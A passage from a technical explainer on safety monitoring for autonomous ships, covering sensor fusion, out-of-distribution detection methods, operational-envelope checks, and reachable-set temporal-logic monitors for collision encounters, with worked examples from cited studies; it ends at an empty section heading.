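Comparing sensors can reveal a vessel that one of them missed, if the software keeps their results separate. Menges and Rasheed distinguish early fusion, which combines the raw signals, from late fusion, which extracts information from each sensor before combining the results. Late fusion makes disagreement between sensors easy to see. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes a late-fusion system that combines independent detections from radar, lidar, ordinary cameras and infrared cameras.

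Sensors can disagree even when none is faulty. *NavEYE* (2026) notes that lidar usually works to only 100 to 200 metres, whereas ships are often several nautical miles away. In a marina in Cyprus, *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) used a lidar and a camera on shore to follow an inflatable boat whose satellite receiver supplied its true position. The lidar was more accurate at close range, but the camera could still follow the boat at distances where the lidar lost it. The software chose whichever sensor it calculated would most reduce the uncertainty in its tracking.

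The cargo ship's software therefore has to consider whether each sensor should have detected the ferry. Suppose the camera has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a ferry a mile away in clear weather and a 3 per cent chance in fog. When no ferry is there, it reports one 2 per cent of the time in either condition. An empty image divides the odds that the ferry is real by about 20 in clear weather, but barely changes them in fog. If the software uses the clear-weather figure in fog, an empty image may lead it to reject a correct radar detection.

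Comparing the detections of two sensors can also give a rough estimate of how many vessels both missed. Suppose radar detects 40 vessels in an area both sensors can observe, the camera detects 30, and 24 vessels are detected by both. Radar found 24 of the camera's 30, or 80 per cent. If radar also found 80 per cent of all vessels in the area, its 40 detections imply a total of about 50. The two sensors together found 46, so both missed about four. This calculation assumes there are no false detections and that the sensors miss vessels independently. But a kayak low in the water is hard for both radar and camera to detect, so the true number of missed vessels is probably higher.

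## Recognising conditions outside the training data

Confidence scores, ensembles and conformal margins depend on the conditions in which designers collected their images, so they can be unreliable when conditions change. The cargo ship also needs monitors that compare present conditions with the training data, or with the conditions its designers planned for. Data unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution.

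### Four kinds of change

Fog, glare and darkness make familiar objects, such as ferries, look different from those in clear-weather training images, even though the correct labels stay the same. Researchers call this covariate shift. *Survey on video anomaly detection in dynamic scenes with moving cameras* (2023) found that most work on camera-based obstacle detection for uncrewed vessels had not considered night scenes. Later that year, *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) reported that the best entries in a maritime vision contest handled night scenes well, but that tiny objects and unfamiliar reflections on the water remained open problems.

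A new kind of object causes semantic shift. A shipping container lost overboard can float with little more than one edge above the water. If a classifier knows only ferries, tugs and buoys, softmax still divides a total probability of one among those three classes, so the container gets a wrong label however sharp the image is. Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues (2015), in *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles*, point out that an obstacle may be a piece of wood, a diver or a pier. Their program separates the water from everything else, so it needs no list of object classes, but it can detect an object only if some of it stands out from the water. *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles* (2020) reports that stereo cameras are likely to miss partly submerged objects, and that standard image-segmentation networks misclassified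 small obstacles.

The ship's own dynamics can change even when every image still resembles the training data. If cargo raises the ship's mass by half, and the reverse thrust and hull resistance stay the same, the stopping distance also rises by half. Weed and barnacles that add 20 per cent to the hull's resistance cut the ship's speed from 10 knots to 9.1 at the same thrust. A planner that still uses the old figures may start a turn or a stop too late.

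Other vessels may move in ways that the training data doesn't cover. For example, a vessel whose software was developed with merchant ships on steady courses may encounter a sailing race in which thirty boats tack every few minutes. Each boat's appearance and speed are ordinary, and only the sequence of movements is unfamiliar. A monitor that examines single images will miss this, and it will also miss a change in the vessel's own handling caused by extra cargo. To detect both, the vessel has to monitor the tracks of other vessels and its own response to its thrusters.

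### Unfamiliar conditions and wrong results

Conditions outside the training data do not always cause a detector to fail, and it can also fail in familiar conditions. For example, it may correctly detect a ferry in colours that no training image contained, but miss a low kayak on a clear day.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how far the two differ in a program that finds runways for landing aircraft. They trained the program on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They also made copies of the test images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. A monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (here, the variety of pixel values), and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set.

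An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. The table gives percentages calculated from the published rates.

| Test images | Detector wrong | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Moderate fog | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Thick fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Frosted blur, medium strength | 39% | 16% | 22% |

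The monitor recognised thick fog, rejecting about 95 per cent of those images. But it rejected correct results about as often as wrong ones, so a rejection gave almost no information about whether the detector had failed on a particular image. It also passed most images with frosted blur, although the blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate.

Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate in such conditions because the conditions are relatively rare. That is harder to accept on a ship, which may spend hours in fog. In thick fog, the monitor would have discarded nearly all the camera's results, even though 71 per cent of them were still correct.

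### Checking the operational envelope

A simpler approach is to write down the permitted conditions and measure whether they hold. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines this kind of monitoring as checking whether the conditions measured by a vehicle's sensors satisfy its written specification. For the cargo ship, the specification might be:

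wind ≤ 30 knots AND waves ≤ 2.5 m AND visibility ≥ 200 m AND vessels within 2 miles ≤ 12

The software checks each condition and raises an alarm if any is false. Engineers can inspect and test such rules one by one, which is much harder with a neural network. With visibility at 300 metres and one ferry nearby, the cargo ship is inside this envelope.

The measurements also have errors, and according to the same 2024 paper, methods for making them are largely unstandardised. Suppose the visibility estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 metres. If the ship has no other information, a reading of 240 metres leaves a 21 per cent chance that the true visibility is below the 200-metre limit. To reduce that chance to about 2 per cent, a designer has to set the alarm at 300 metres. The error in the traffic count is more awkward, because the count includes only the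 vessels the ship has detected. In fog, it may fall because the cameras are missing boats.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reports that Rødseth and colleagues proposed an operational envelope for ships that includes the capabilities of human operators and the available fallbacks, as well as conditions such as weather and traffic. At ten knots, the cargo ship covers 300 metres in 58 seconds. If it may sail in fog only while the operator can respond within 30 seconds, it leaves its envelope when the operator becomes too busy with another vessel to do so, even if the weather has not changed.

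Separate limits for each condition also don't account for combinations. A ship may handle 30 knots of wind, 2.5-metre waves and poor visibility separately but not together. Ten conditions at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, far more than anyone can test at sea. Designers can add rules for combinations they know are dangerous, such as a lower wind limit in a narrow channel, but the rest remain untested.

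No rule will cover a condition that nobody listed. For example, a flood may wash tree trunks into a channel whose specification covers only wind, waves, visibility and traffic. A rule also has no effect if the ship can't detect the condition it covers. The designers may know that drifting fishing nets can foul the thrusters, but the ship may have no sensor that detects nets.

The envelope can also be wrong. Suppose the designers set the wind limit at 30 knots because that was the strongest wind in which the thrusters could hold the ship's heading with an empty deck. A deck load that doubles the side area also doubles the wind force, if the drag coefficient and the point where the force acts stay the same. The ship then reaches the thrusters' limit at 30/√2, or about 21 knots. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) lists distinguishing a system that has left its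 envelope from one whose model of the envelope is wrong as an open problem. Here, an unexplained swing of the bow in a 21-knot wind would be evidence that the model is wrong.

A ship's operating envelope may be correct and still include conditions missing from its software's training data. For example, a cargo ship may be permitted to sail in 200 metres' visibility when its camera software was trained only on images taken in visibility of at least a mile. Designers use learned detectors to find such gaps.

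### Distance in feature space

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer uses them to calculate the class scores. Training tends to give images of the same class similar features. A common test for unfamiliar images measures how far the features f of a new image lie from the nearest class:

d² = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training data, and Σ is their covariance. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance used earlier on engine temperatures, calculated separately for each class.

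Suppose a network has only two uncorrelated features, each with a variance of one. Tugs average (2, 1) and ferries (6, 3). An image with features (4, 8) has a squared distance of 53 from the tug average and 29 from the ferry average, so d², the smaller of the two, is 29. If the features of each class are normally distributed, only one per cent of a class's images have a squared distance above 9.2 from its average, so the program flags this image. An image at (3, 1.5) has d² = 1.25, and the program accepts it as a tug. It would also accept an image of a half-sunk container as a tug if the image had those same features.

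Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this weakness has no simple fix. A network learns the features that separate its training classes from each other, but nothing in its training makes it learn the features that would separate those classes from anything else. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Given one dog image and one image from a training class, feature distance would rank the dog as less familiar only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

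Irrelevant features add to the problem. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on a much larger collection of photographs and kept only the features most useful for spotting a particular set of new images, which improved the ranking by more than ten percentage points on average. However, choosing those features required examples of the new images, and the best features for one set made the detector worse on others.

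Training the network with an extra class called "other" may only help it recognise unfamiliar objects that resemble the examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It correctly placed bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice. A ship's network trained with logs and oil drums as "other" might similarly place a floating barrel in that class but fail on a container.

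Another technique is to train the network to give uncertain answers on unrelated images. In one test, this usually improved the detection of new objects but cut accuracy on altered images of familiar ones by more than ten per cent. A ship's network trained this way could therefore become somewhat better at noticing unfamiliar objects, such as containers, but recognise fewer ferries in fog.

### Reconstruction error and disagreement

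An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. It learns to do this on normal data, so a large difference between the two suggests that the input is abnormal.

An autoencoder can have no reconstruction error on data far outside its training set if the data follow the usual pattern. Suppose a ship's thruster angle and rate of turn, suitably scaled, are always equal in normal operation. A simple autoencoder can store their average and use it to reconstruct both. The pair (2, 2) comes back unchanged. If the thruster turns but the ship doesn't, the pair (2, 0) comes back as (1, 1), with a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. But (10, 10) also comes back unchanged, even if the largest value in the training data was 3.

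In *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) used one network to predict a vessel's motion over the next minute from the past minute of data, and an autoencoder to check whether the predicted motion was normal. They simulated five surface and underwater vessels and added sensor noise, shifts in rudder angle and sudden currents. For most vessels, their program detected these changes better than two other methods, one based on the network's output and one based on distance.

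Disagreement between ensemble members, or between passes of Monte Carlo dropout, can also reveal unfamiliar data. But Li and colleagues point out that disagreement shrinks as the amount of training data grows. Networks trained on unlimited images of ferries and tugs would agree almost completely on how to separate the two, and could then also agree on the wrong label for a container.

### A test on maritime images

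Few studies have tested these methods on images from a vessel's own cameras. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, knew of no earlier work on recognising unusual scenes from on-board cameras. In their monitor, a vision-language model describes each image in one sentence that covers the objects and hazards relevant to navigation. A second model converts the sentence into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists.

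The program compares e with the embeddings e_i of 1,000 stored images of normal scenes:

s = 1 − max over i of (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals one when the two lists point in the same direction. The score s is therefore near zero if at least one stored scene closely matches the new one. Christensen and colleagues compared each stored image with the other 999 and set the threshold at 0.2375, a value that 95 per cent of the scores did not exceed.

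They then tested the monitor on 100 more normal images and ten that they had edited to show hazards such as a burning dock, sheets of ice and floating containers. It flagged all ten hazards and about four of the normal images. This is promising, but ten out of ten is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69 per cent. Christensen and colleagues describe the test as small and its hazards as synthetic.

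The method also depends on what the model's sentence includes. If the model doesn't mention a container because only one edge shows above the water, the sentence's embedding will match that of an ordinary harbour scene. Each assessment takes one or two seconds, including the time to query a model over the internet. The monitor therefore stops working when the ship loses its connection, unless the ship carries the models on board.

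### ODiSAR: forecasting a ferry's motion

*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) tests ODiSAR, a successor to the two-network program. ODiSAR uses a single transformer, a type of neural network that learns which earlier points in a sequence matter most for each prediction. The transformer uses recent data on a vessel's motion and controls to forecast its forward and sideways speeds, rate of turn, roll angle and roll rate. A small additional network then tries to reconstruct the forecast.

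During training, the program minimises the sum of two errors:

Forecast error = (1/h) Σ ‖ŷ_i − y_i‖²

Reconstruction error = (1/h) Σ ‖ỹ_i − ŷ_i‖²

Here y_i is the actual motion at step i, ŷ_i the forecast, ỹ_i the reconstruction of the forecast, and h the number of steps. In use, ODiSAR also makes several forecasts with Monte Carlo dropout and calculates their variance.

Isaku and colleagues use data from normal operation to set one threshold for the reconstruction error and another for the variance. Each threshold is μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that measure, and k sets the sensitivity. With k = 3, the example they give, about 0.13 per cent of forecasts in normal operation would exceed the threshold if the values were normally distributed. Errors that can't be negative often have a long upper tail, however, and 1.8 per cent would exceed it if they followed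 an exponential distribution.

The two thresholds divide the forecasts into four categories:

| | Variance below threshold | Variance above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error below threshold | Normal, confident | Normal, uncertain |
| Reconstruction error above threshold | Out-of-distribution, confident | Out-of-distribution, uncertain |

For each forecast flagged as out-of-distribution, the program also lists the three motions with the largest reconstruction errors. In one example these were forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Across the vessel tests, roll angle and roll rate were among the motions listed most often, which is consistent with disturbances caused by wind and waves. An engineer can use the list to see which motions are affected, but it doesn't identify the cause.

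The tests used a professional bridge simulator and a model of the ferry *Basto Fosen*, which has one steerable thruster at each end. In 20-minute runs, the ferry made zigzags, turns and random manoeuvres at constant propeller speed. Between minutes 7 and 14, the experimenters gradually added wind, waves and current, for example an 18-knot wind with gusts and a 6-knot current. One pattern began and ended in calm, another began in calm and ended with gusts only, and a third began and ended with light wind and waves.

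### Ranking and thresholds

The ferry results use two measures of performance. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a score ranks unfamiliar data above familiar data. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar cases caught against the share of familiar cases flagged by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one.

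Suppose three familiar cases score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar case scores higher in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83 per cent. A random score would average 50 per cent.

F1 measures performance at one chosen threshold. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unfamiliar cases caught:

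F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 35 of 100 cases are unfamiliar, a program that flags all 100 has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.35 and an F1 score of 0.52, even though it does not distinguish unfamiliar cases from familiar ones.

Isaku and colleagues compared ODiSAR with a method that used only the forecast error. These are the overall results for the ferry when they trained the programs on all types of manoeuvre:

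| Measure | ODiSAR | Forecast error alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| F1 for out-of-distribution forecasts | 94% | 64% |
| F1 for normal forecasts | 96% | 54% |
| Normal forecasts passed when the threshold catches 95% of the others | 95.1% | 92.7% |

Forecast error alone and ODiSAR rank the data almost equally well, but their F1 scores differ by 30 points. These scores imply that forecast error alone misclassified about 40 per cent of the forecasts and ODiSAR about 5 per cent. Since the disturbance lasted about a third of each run, nearly all the mistakes from forecast error must have been false alarms, which means its threshold was far too low.

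The last row of the table shows the effect of a better threshold. If both methods caught 95 per cent of the disturbed forecasts, their F1 scores would be about 93 per cent for ODiSAR and 91 per cent for forecast error, so most of the 30-point gap comes from the choice of threshold. ODiSAR's advantage is larger in one of the three disturbance patterns, where at the same 95 per cent detection rate it passed 95.6 per cent of normal forecasts, while forecast error passed only 64.2 per cent.

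In practice, a designer can't choose the threshold that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar cases, because that requires examples of conditions nobody has foreseen. ODiSAR avoids this problem by setting its thresholds from normal data alone, and they worked well in this test. They may not work as well in a sea whose normal variation differs from the simulator's. A high AUROC would not reveal this, because it doesn't depend on the chosen threshold.

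When ODiSAR was trained only on random manoeuvres, its F1 score for out-of-distribution forecasts fell to 90 per cent, while its AUROC stayed at about 98 per cent. It could therefore handle zigzags and turns it had not been trained on, at least for the same simulated ferry.

Most of the forecasts that ODiSAR flagged were also uncertain. In the ferry tests, 33 to 39 per cent of all forecasts were out-of-distribution and uncertain, and fewer than 5 per cent were out-of-distribution and confident. Isaku and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone is insufficient and that reconstruction error is the more decisive measure. The ferry results support this only weakly, because the two measures mostly agreed. A second test, in which they added noise to the position data of a simulated indoor robot, gives better evidence. About half of the robot's forecasts had a high reconstruction error but none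 had a high variance, so an alarm that used variance alone would have missed them all.

The reconstruction error measures the difference between the forecast and ODiSAR's reconstruction of it, not the ship's actual motion, so the program can raise an alarm before the forecast minute has passed. But the error can stay low if the transformer produces an ordinary-looking forecast that turns out to be wrong, for example because a thruster fails without warning halfway through the minute. The ship should therefore also compare each forecast with what happened, although that check comes later.

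All the ferry data came from a simulator, and a 6-knot current is much stronger than most ships meet outside tidal narrows. The cargo ship's problems are smaller: a false cross-current of a fifth of a knot and a 20 per cent loss in one thruster. The test also treated the added wind, waves and current as abnormal whether or not they endangered the ferry. A ship at sea has to treat much of this weather as normal, which makes real trouble harder to detect.

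### What no detector can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any program could learn to recognise new kinds of object if its training data contained no examples of them. They call the task learnable if a single method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, for every combination of familiar and new data under consideration.

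Suppose a share α of the images that a ship meets show new objects. The overall error is:

R(α) = (1 − α) × R_familiar + α × R_new

R(α) is a weighted sum of R_familiar, the error rate on familiar objects, and R_new, the share of new objects that the program accepts as familiar. Fang and colleagues prove that the task is learnable only if the lowest possible R(α) equals the same weighted sum of the lowest possible R_familiar and the lowest possible R_new, each minimised on its own.

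This condition can fail when familiar and new objects look alike. Suppose 20 per cent of familiar images and 20 per cent of new ones show identical dark shapes a few pixels high, and the rest are easy to tell apart. A program can bring R_familiar to zero by accepting the dark shapes, or R_new to zero by rejecting them, so the weighted sum of the separate minimums is zero. But it can't do both, and accepting the shapes gives an overall error of 0.2α, while rejecting them gives 0.2(1 − α).

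If new objects make up 10 per cent of the images, accepting the shapes as familiar gives an error of 2 per cent and rejecting them gives 18 per cent. If new objects make up 90 per cent, the two error rates are reversed. Because the training data contain no new objects, a designer could not tell which choice is better even with a million more familiar images.

Fang and colleagues prove that telling new images from familiar ones can be unlearnable for broad families of classifiers, even when the two groups don't overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and an image that falls in a gap may show a familiar kind of scene that nobody photographed or something new. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers should not expect one method to work everywhere.

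The same paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when new images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends the theory and also finds that some of the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning called non-uniform learnability. Under this definition, the amount of data needed can differ from case to case, so a ship's designer might know that enough data would solve the problem but not how much is needed.

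Detectors may still be useful, but these theorems rule out a guarantee that covers everything that might appear. Anyone who claims a guarantee therefore has to state what kinds of new objects it assumes.

### Looking for failure instead of novelty

A vessel can ignore some unfamiliar conditions, such as a ferry's unusual paint, if its camera and radar still locate the ferry correctly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong results. They warn that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on these scores doesn't identify the one that best detects errors.

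The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues included a monitor of this kind. It recorded the range of values in the network's last layer for detections that were correct in training, then rejected any new detection whose values fell outside those ranges. On unaltered images, it rejected 20 per cent of wrong results and 8 per cent of correct ones. The monitor based on brightness and similar properties rejected as many wrong results, but also 19 per cent of correct ones.

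The advantage disappeared when the images were badly damaged. With the strongest added noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected only 6 per cent of those errors but 46 per cent of the correct results. The noise had disturbed the values the monitor relied on. The simpler monitor rejected all of these images, which was better because the detector was usually wrong.

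Dario and colleagues tested both of these monitors together on unaltered images, along with a check that the aircraft was inside its operational envelope. The combination caught 48 per cent of the wrong results but also rejected 39 per cent of the correct ones. Discarding the same number of images at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the wrong results, so the combination did only somewhat better than chance. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that monitors which reject so many correct results are not ready for safety-critical use.

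Looking for failure is more promising for changes in the ship's dynamics, because the ship can often measure the relevant quantities. For example, a ship with an unfamiliar load may be able to estimate its own mass from how quickly its speed changes when it adjusts the thrust. The software can then recalculate the stopping distance and raise an alarm only if the ship can no longer stop within the distance at which its sensors can detect an obstacle.

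New objects are harder, because a limit similar to the one Fang and colleagues describe applies to failures. If open water and a container just below the surface produce identical camera, radar and lidar data, any monitor that uses only those data must produce the same output in both cases. To tell them apart, the ship needs another source of information, such as forward-looking sonar. Without one, it can only slow down where floating containers are likely, to reduce the damage from a collision.

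## Judging whether a planned manoeuvre is safe

A planned manoeuvre can be unsafe even when the equipment is sound, the tracks are accurate and the conditions are familiar. The cargo ship's planner may choose a turn that passes too close to the ferry, or turn too late. To catch this in time, a monitor has to predict where both vessels will go and test the prediction against a rule.

### From a traffic rule to a formula

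Navigators understand the phrase "crossing so as to involve risk of collision", but it must be defined numerically before a computer can apply it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides the translation of road traffic rules into two steps. Codification writes the structure of the rule in logic, and concretisation gives each term a measurable meaning. Concretisation takes more judgement at sea, because the COLREGs do not define risk of collision in metres or minutes.

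Signal temporal logic is a common language for such rules. It joins statements about measured quantities with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, used it at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) to monitor encounters between two power-driven vessels. They built each rule from predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment. A crossing encounter has three:

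- Position: the other vessel lies between 10 and 112.5 degrees to starboard of the bow.
- Heading: the other vessel's heading is between 10 and 170 degrees to the left of one's own, so it is moving across from right to left.
- Collision risk: the vessels' relative speed is high enough to close the distance between them within a set time, t_h.

In a head-on encounter, the other vessel lies within 10 degrees of the bow and its heading is within 10 degrees of the opposite direction. The monitor joins the predicates and requires them to hold over a time interval:

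ALWAYS, from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds ahead: (position AND heading AND collision risk)

The interval stops the monitor from reacting to a momentary condition. Dietrich and colleagues chose short intervals to suit model vessels in a pool. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) requires an encounter to last at least as long as the vessel's reaction time and ranks its rules by priority.

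The collision-risk predicate is conservative because it uses the relative speed but ignores the direction of relative motion. If the cargo ship makes 10 knots and a ferry crosses at right angles at 14, their relative speed is 17.2 knots. With t_h set to five minutes, the predicate is true whenever the ferry is within 1.4 nautical miles, even if it will pass well astern.

These formulas don't apply under Rule 19, so in fog the cargo ship needs a different one, such as a minimum passing distance.

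### How far a rule is from failing

A formula for the rule "stay at least 200 metres from the ferry" that returns only "true" or "false" gives the same result for a pass at 201 metres as for one at 900. Robustness is the margin by which a formula holds, and it is negative when the formula fails. For this rule, the robustness at any moment is the range to the ferry in metres minus 200.

The margin, or robustness, of a longer formula is calculated from the margins of its parts. "And" takes the smallest, "or" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. If the predicted ranges at one-minute intervals are 420, 260, 230 and 310 metres, the margins for "at least 200 metres" are 220, 60, 30 and 110 metres, so the margin for "always at least 200 metres" is 30 metres.

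When a formula combines distances, speeds and angles, the smallest margin means little unless all the margins have the same unit. Dietrich and colleagues divide distances by the vessel's maximum speed, speeds by its maximum acceleration, and angles by its maximum rate of turn, so every margin is in seconds. For collision risk, the robustness is:

h = (relative speed − distance / t_h) / maximum acceleration

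Their paper prints this formula with the opposite sign, but the version here fits the way they calculate its upper and lower bounds.

Engineers can also use such formulas before a vessel sails. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) search for encounters in which a learned controller breaks the rules, then train it on those encounters.

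### From one predicted track to a set

A single predicted track does not show the uncertainty in the prediction. A reachable set contains every state, including position, heading and speed, that a vessel could be in at a given time, based on its possible starting states and the disturbances that may act on it. The sets for successive moments form a reachable tube.

The monitor finds the smallest and largest margins anywhere in the set, which turns one number into an interval. Suppose the cargo ship has left the channel, and its designers require it to pass at least 200 metres from the ferry:

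| Predicted range at the closest point | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 260 m | −50 to +60 m | Undecided |
| 215 to 245 m | +15 to +45 m | Clear pass |
| 120 to 190 m | −80 to −10 m | Too close |

In the first case, a single track through the middle of the set would pass at 205 metres and satisfy the rule, but the interval shows that the ferry could come within 150 metres. If there is time, the ship can take more measurements to narrow the interval. Otherwise, it should treat "undecided" as unsafe.

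In the formulas for crossing and head-on encounters, by contrast, a positive margin means danger. A cautious vessel therefore acts as soon as the upper bound becomes positive, while an optimistic one waits until the lower bound does too. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) compared the two policies in four simulated runs of a head-on encounter. The two cautious runs took 142 time steps and the two optimistic ones 147, so acting early did not lengthen the run in this example.

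### Disturbances from a hundred trials

The reachable set depends on which disturbances are included when it is calculated. Mahesh, Paine and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis*, point out that a set covering everything a vessel might meet on a long mission would have to be calculated as if conditions were always at their worst. Nearly every manoeuvre by the cargo ship would then be classed as undecided.

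Dietrich and colleagues measured the disturbances instead. They ran about 100 trials in a laboratory pool, sending a model vessel across with randomly chosen thruster commands while motion-capture cameras recorded its movement. From each trial they calculated the force that the equations of motion could not explain:

b = M · dν/dt − τ + C(ν)ν + D(ν)ν

Here ν is the vessel's velocity, M its mass and inertia, τ the commanded force, C the effects of rotation and D the drag. The residual b is the same kind that reveals a weak thruster, but it is used to set the size of the disturbance in a simulation. Each component of b ranged from its smallest to its largest value in the trials, with separate ranges for still water and waves. The simulation treated every value in a range as equally likely because there were too few data to estimate a more precise distribution.

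They then simulated 1,500 trajectories for each of four speed ranges and fitted an ellipsoid around the results at each time step. A further 1,500 trajectories tested how often a vessel left the tube formed by these ellipsoids. A vessel's dynamics don't depend on where it is or which way it points, so during a voyage the software only has to move and rotate the stored tube to match the other vessel's position and heading.

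The test gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, in waves, at least 95.6 to 97.1 per cent of new simulated trajectories stay inside the tube, depending on the speed range. The chance that an unrepresentative test sample makes such a claim false is at most one in a billion. Requiring this much confidence lowers the percentage that the test can guarantee. Even if none of the 1,500 test trajectories had left the tube, the true rate of departures could still be 1.4 per cent, because a rate that high would produce the same result about once in a billion tests.

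Krasowski and colleagues prove that this guarantee also applies to the traffic rule. If a trajectory stays in the tube, its margin lies between the smallest and largest margins the monitor found there. The true margin therefore falls inside that interval at least as often as the trajectory stays in the tube. A designer can raise the passing distance from 200 to 300 metres without running new simulations.

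This flexibility makes the intervals wider than necessary. For a simulated four-rotor drone, Krasowski and colleagues also calculated an interval directly from the margins of individual trajectories. The tube gave an interval 1.7 times as wide, but evaluating it took only 0.4 seconds. The direct method took 6.6 seconds because it needed new simulations.

### Head-on and crossing encounters in the pool

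Dietrich and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-metre model tugboat that met a 2.6-metre model drillship. When the upper bound became positive, the tug turned 46 degrees to starboard and later steered parallel to its original course. They ran some trials in still water and others in waves 2.5 to 3.5 centimetres high, equivalent to waves of 2.0 to 2.8 metres for an 80-metre ship.

They compared the monitor with two others. One used ordinary signal temporal logic on a single predicted track through the centres of the reachable sets. The other combined the position predicate with the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA), a common measure of collision risk. If both vessels hold course and speed, this time is

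TCPA = −(p · v) / ‖v‖²

where p is the other vessel's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity. Each monitor had 20 trials in still water and 20 in waves. Small differences in the starting headings changed some intended head-on encounters into crossings and the reverse, so the numbers of each type vary. The counts of missed encounters and collisions below come from the published rates.

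| Encounter | Monitor | Encounters | Missed | Collisions | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, still water | Reachable sets | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.70 s |
| | Ordinary logic | 6 | 3 | 0 | 7.80 s |
| | TCPA | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 s |
| Head-on, waves | Reachable sets | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5.54 s |
| | Ordinary logic | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8.64 s |
| | TCPA | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.95 s |
| Crossing, still water | Reachable sets | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4.04 s |
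| | Ordinary logic | 14 | 0 | 1 | 6.18 s |
| | TCPA | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.95 s |
| Crossing, waves | Reachable sets | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5.61 s |
| | Ordinary logic | 12 | 0 | 1 | 5.50 s |
| | TCPA | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.89 s |

The new monitor detected all 40 of its encounters and had no collisions. Ordinary logic had five collisions in 40, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. TCPA had one, too few to distinguish it from the new monitor. No collisions in 40 encounters is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9 per cent.

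Dietrich and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that their monitor consistently detects encounters earlier than both alternatives. TCPA gave the earlier average alarm in three of the four situations, and ordinary logic was slightly earlier for crossings in waves. Their better argument against TCPA is that it was sensitive to the tug's starting heading, so some alarms came too early and others too late.

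The advantage over ordinary logic may also come partly from settings. In simulation, doubling t_h from 10 to 20 seconds brought the new monitor's alarm forward from 6.8 to 4.0 seconds. Ordinary logic with a longer t_h might also have turned earlier and avoided some collisions, but the study reports no such test. Every run produced an encounter, so the study does not measure needless turns, and a monitor that always turned at once would also have scored perfectly for detection.

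Another simulation gives stronger evidence for using sets. Dietrich and colleagues changed the formula so that it became true only at the start of an encounter, when there was no encounter yet but one was about to begin and persist. Ordinary logic then detected encounters only sporadically, because a single track has to satisfy both conditions at the same time step, and a monitor that runs only once or twice a second can easily miss that step. The new monitor still detected every encounter, at an average of 6.7 seconds.

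### What changes for a full-sized ship

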